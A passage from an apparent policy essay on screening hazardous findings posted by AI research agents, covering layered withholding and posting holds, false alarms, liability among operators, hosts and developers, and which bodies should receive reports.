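The designs would work better together. Suppose trained agents withhold 70% of hazardous findings and a hold on posting catches 90% of the rest. Then 3% get out, compared with 30% with training alone and 10% with the hold alone. The combined figure would be higher if the agents and the screening software ran on the same model and missed the same hazards. A sensible host would start with these two checks, seal the few records its reviewers decide to withhold, and open them only to verified operators.

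### Objections

Reviewers would accumulate a store of hazardous findings that someone could steal, so it is best that they keep very little. After each decision, they can return the full text to the operator, delete their own copy, and keep only a digital fingerprint, a short code that identifies an exact copy of a file without revealing its contents. No procedure removes the risk completely, but screening is not its only source. Research platforms already keep detailed logs, including logs of every workflow that goes through Jiang and colleagues' hub.

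Secrecy can also hurt defenders. Doctors need to know if a treatment may fail, and drug developers need to know why. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that limiting access to AI models may leave outsiders knowing less about what the models can do. Withheld findings should therefore go to defenders quickly. A firm deadline could have prevented the long wait for the new botulinum strain. For example, a reporting body could be given a few days to alert public health laboratories and the drug's manufacturer. This would still leave out some people who could help, such as an academic with an idea that nobody knew to ask about.

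A more political objection is that a few companies would gain control over science. Tomašev and colleagues accept that restricting access concentrates power, and each of the four designs gives some power to a host, a custodian or a model developer. Independent reviewers and a right of appeal would help. *Epistemic Norms* proposes sending a disputed restriction to a new committee, where at least half the members are new to the case, and publishing the members' names. Naming them makes them accountable but could also expose them to pressure from companies or governments. These safeguards would help least with the fourth design, because nobody can appeal to a committee about how a company trained its model. The company could at least publish its criteria and how often its agents withhold harmless work.

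False alarms would slow ordinary research, and broader filters would slow it more. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, filtered a collection of coronavirus papers with three lists of terms. The narrowest list removed 0.46% of the collection and the broadest removed 70.40%. They were cleaning data, not screening posts, but a platform that used the broadest list would hold up most coronavirus research posted there.

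A host can reduce the delay with a narrow filter and a deadline. A held post would appear automatically if no reviewer had signed a restriction within three days, and the agent could keep working in the meantime. Posts on the few most dangerous subjects should stay hidden until someone approves them, because otherwise an overworked team would release hazards by default. Three days is still a long time for agents that normally read each other's notes within minutes.

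### Who would be responsible

Tomašev and colleagues think existing law mostly fits research by agents. Employers can be liable for their employees' negligence, and manufacturers for defective products. To apply these principles, a court would need records of which agent or person took each action, and why.

On an open platform, it would make sense to hold the operator responsible first, because the operator chose the model and the subject and decided whether the agent could post without approval. The host should be responsible for ignoring its own procedures, and the developer for safeguards it knew were faulty. If an agent combines harmless posts from three other agents into something dangerous, its operator is the fairest person to hold responsible, because no other agent had the whole finding. These are inferences about what would be fair, not statements of current law.

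Operators who report promptly would need some protection, or they would switch the reporting off. A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but Slavkovik and colleagues say it is unclear whether it covers people who have an agent report for them. It is also legally unsettled who is liable when an agent wrongly discloses something.

### Where reports would go

Suppose the hobbyist in Ohio runs an agent on a Chinese model and posts on Beach.Science, whose developers work for or with two Swiss companies. It is not obvious which country should receive a report. Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure ends with a regulator, but they do not specify which country's. Tomašev and colleagues suggest international consortia for subjects such as pandemic countermeasures, but leave open how to structure them safely.

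One workable arrangement, again an inference, would be for each country to have a contact point for the operators who live there, and for a neutral international body to serve everyone else. The CERT Coordination Center already plays a similar role for software flaws. A contact point could tell its foreign counterparts that a serious finding exists and which sites have copies, without describing the finding. It would share the details only with people who could act on them, and might need an export licence to do so.

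Governments might be tempted to keep a reported finding for their own use, which is also a concern about the NSA's role in cryptography. So biological reports could go to an independent nonprofit first. But a nonprofit can't make a foreign host delete a post, and a government usually couldn't either without help from the host's country.
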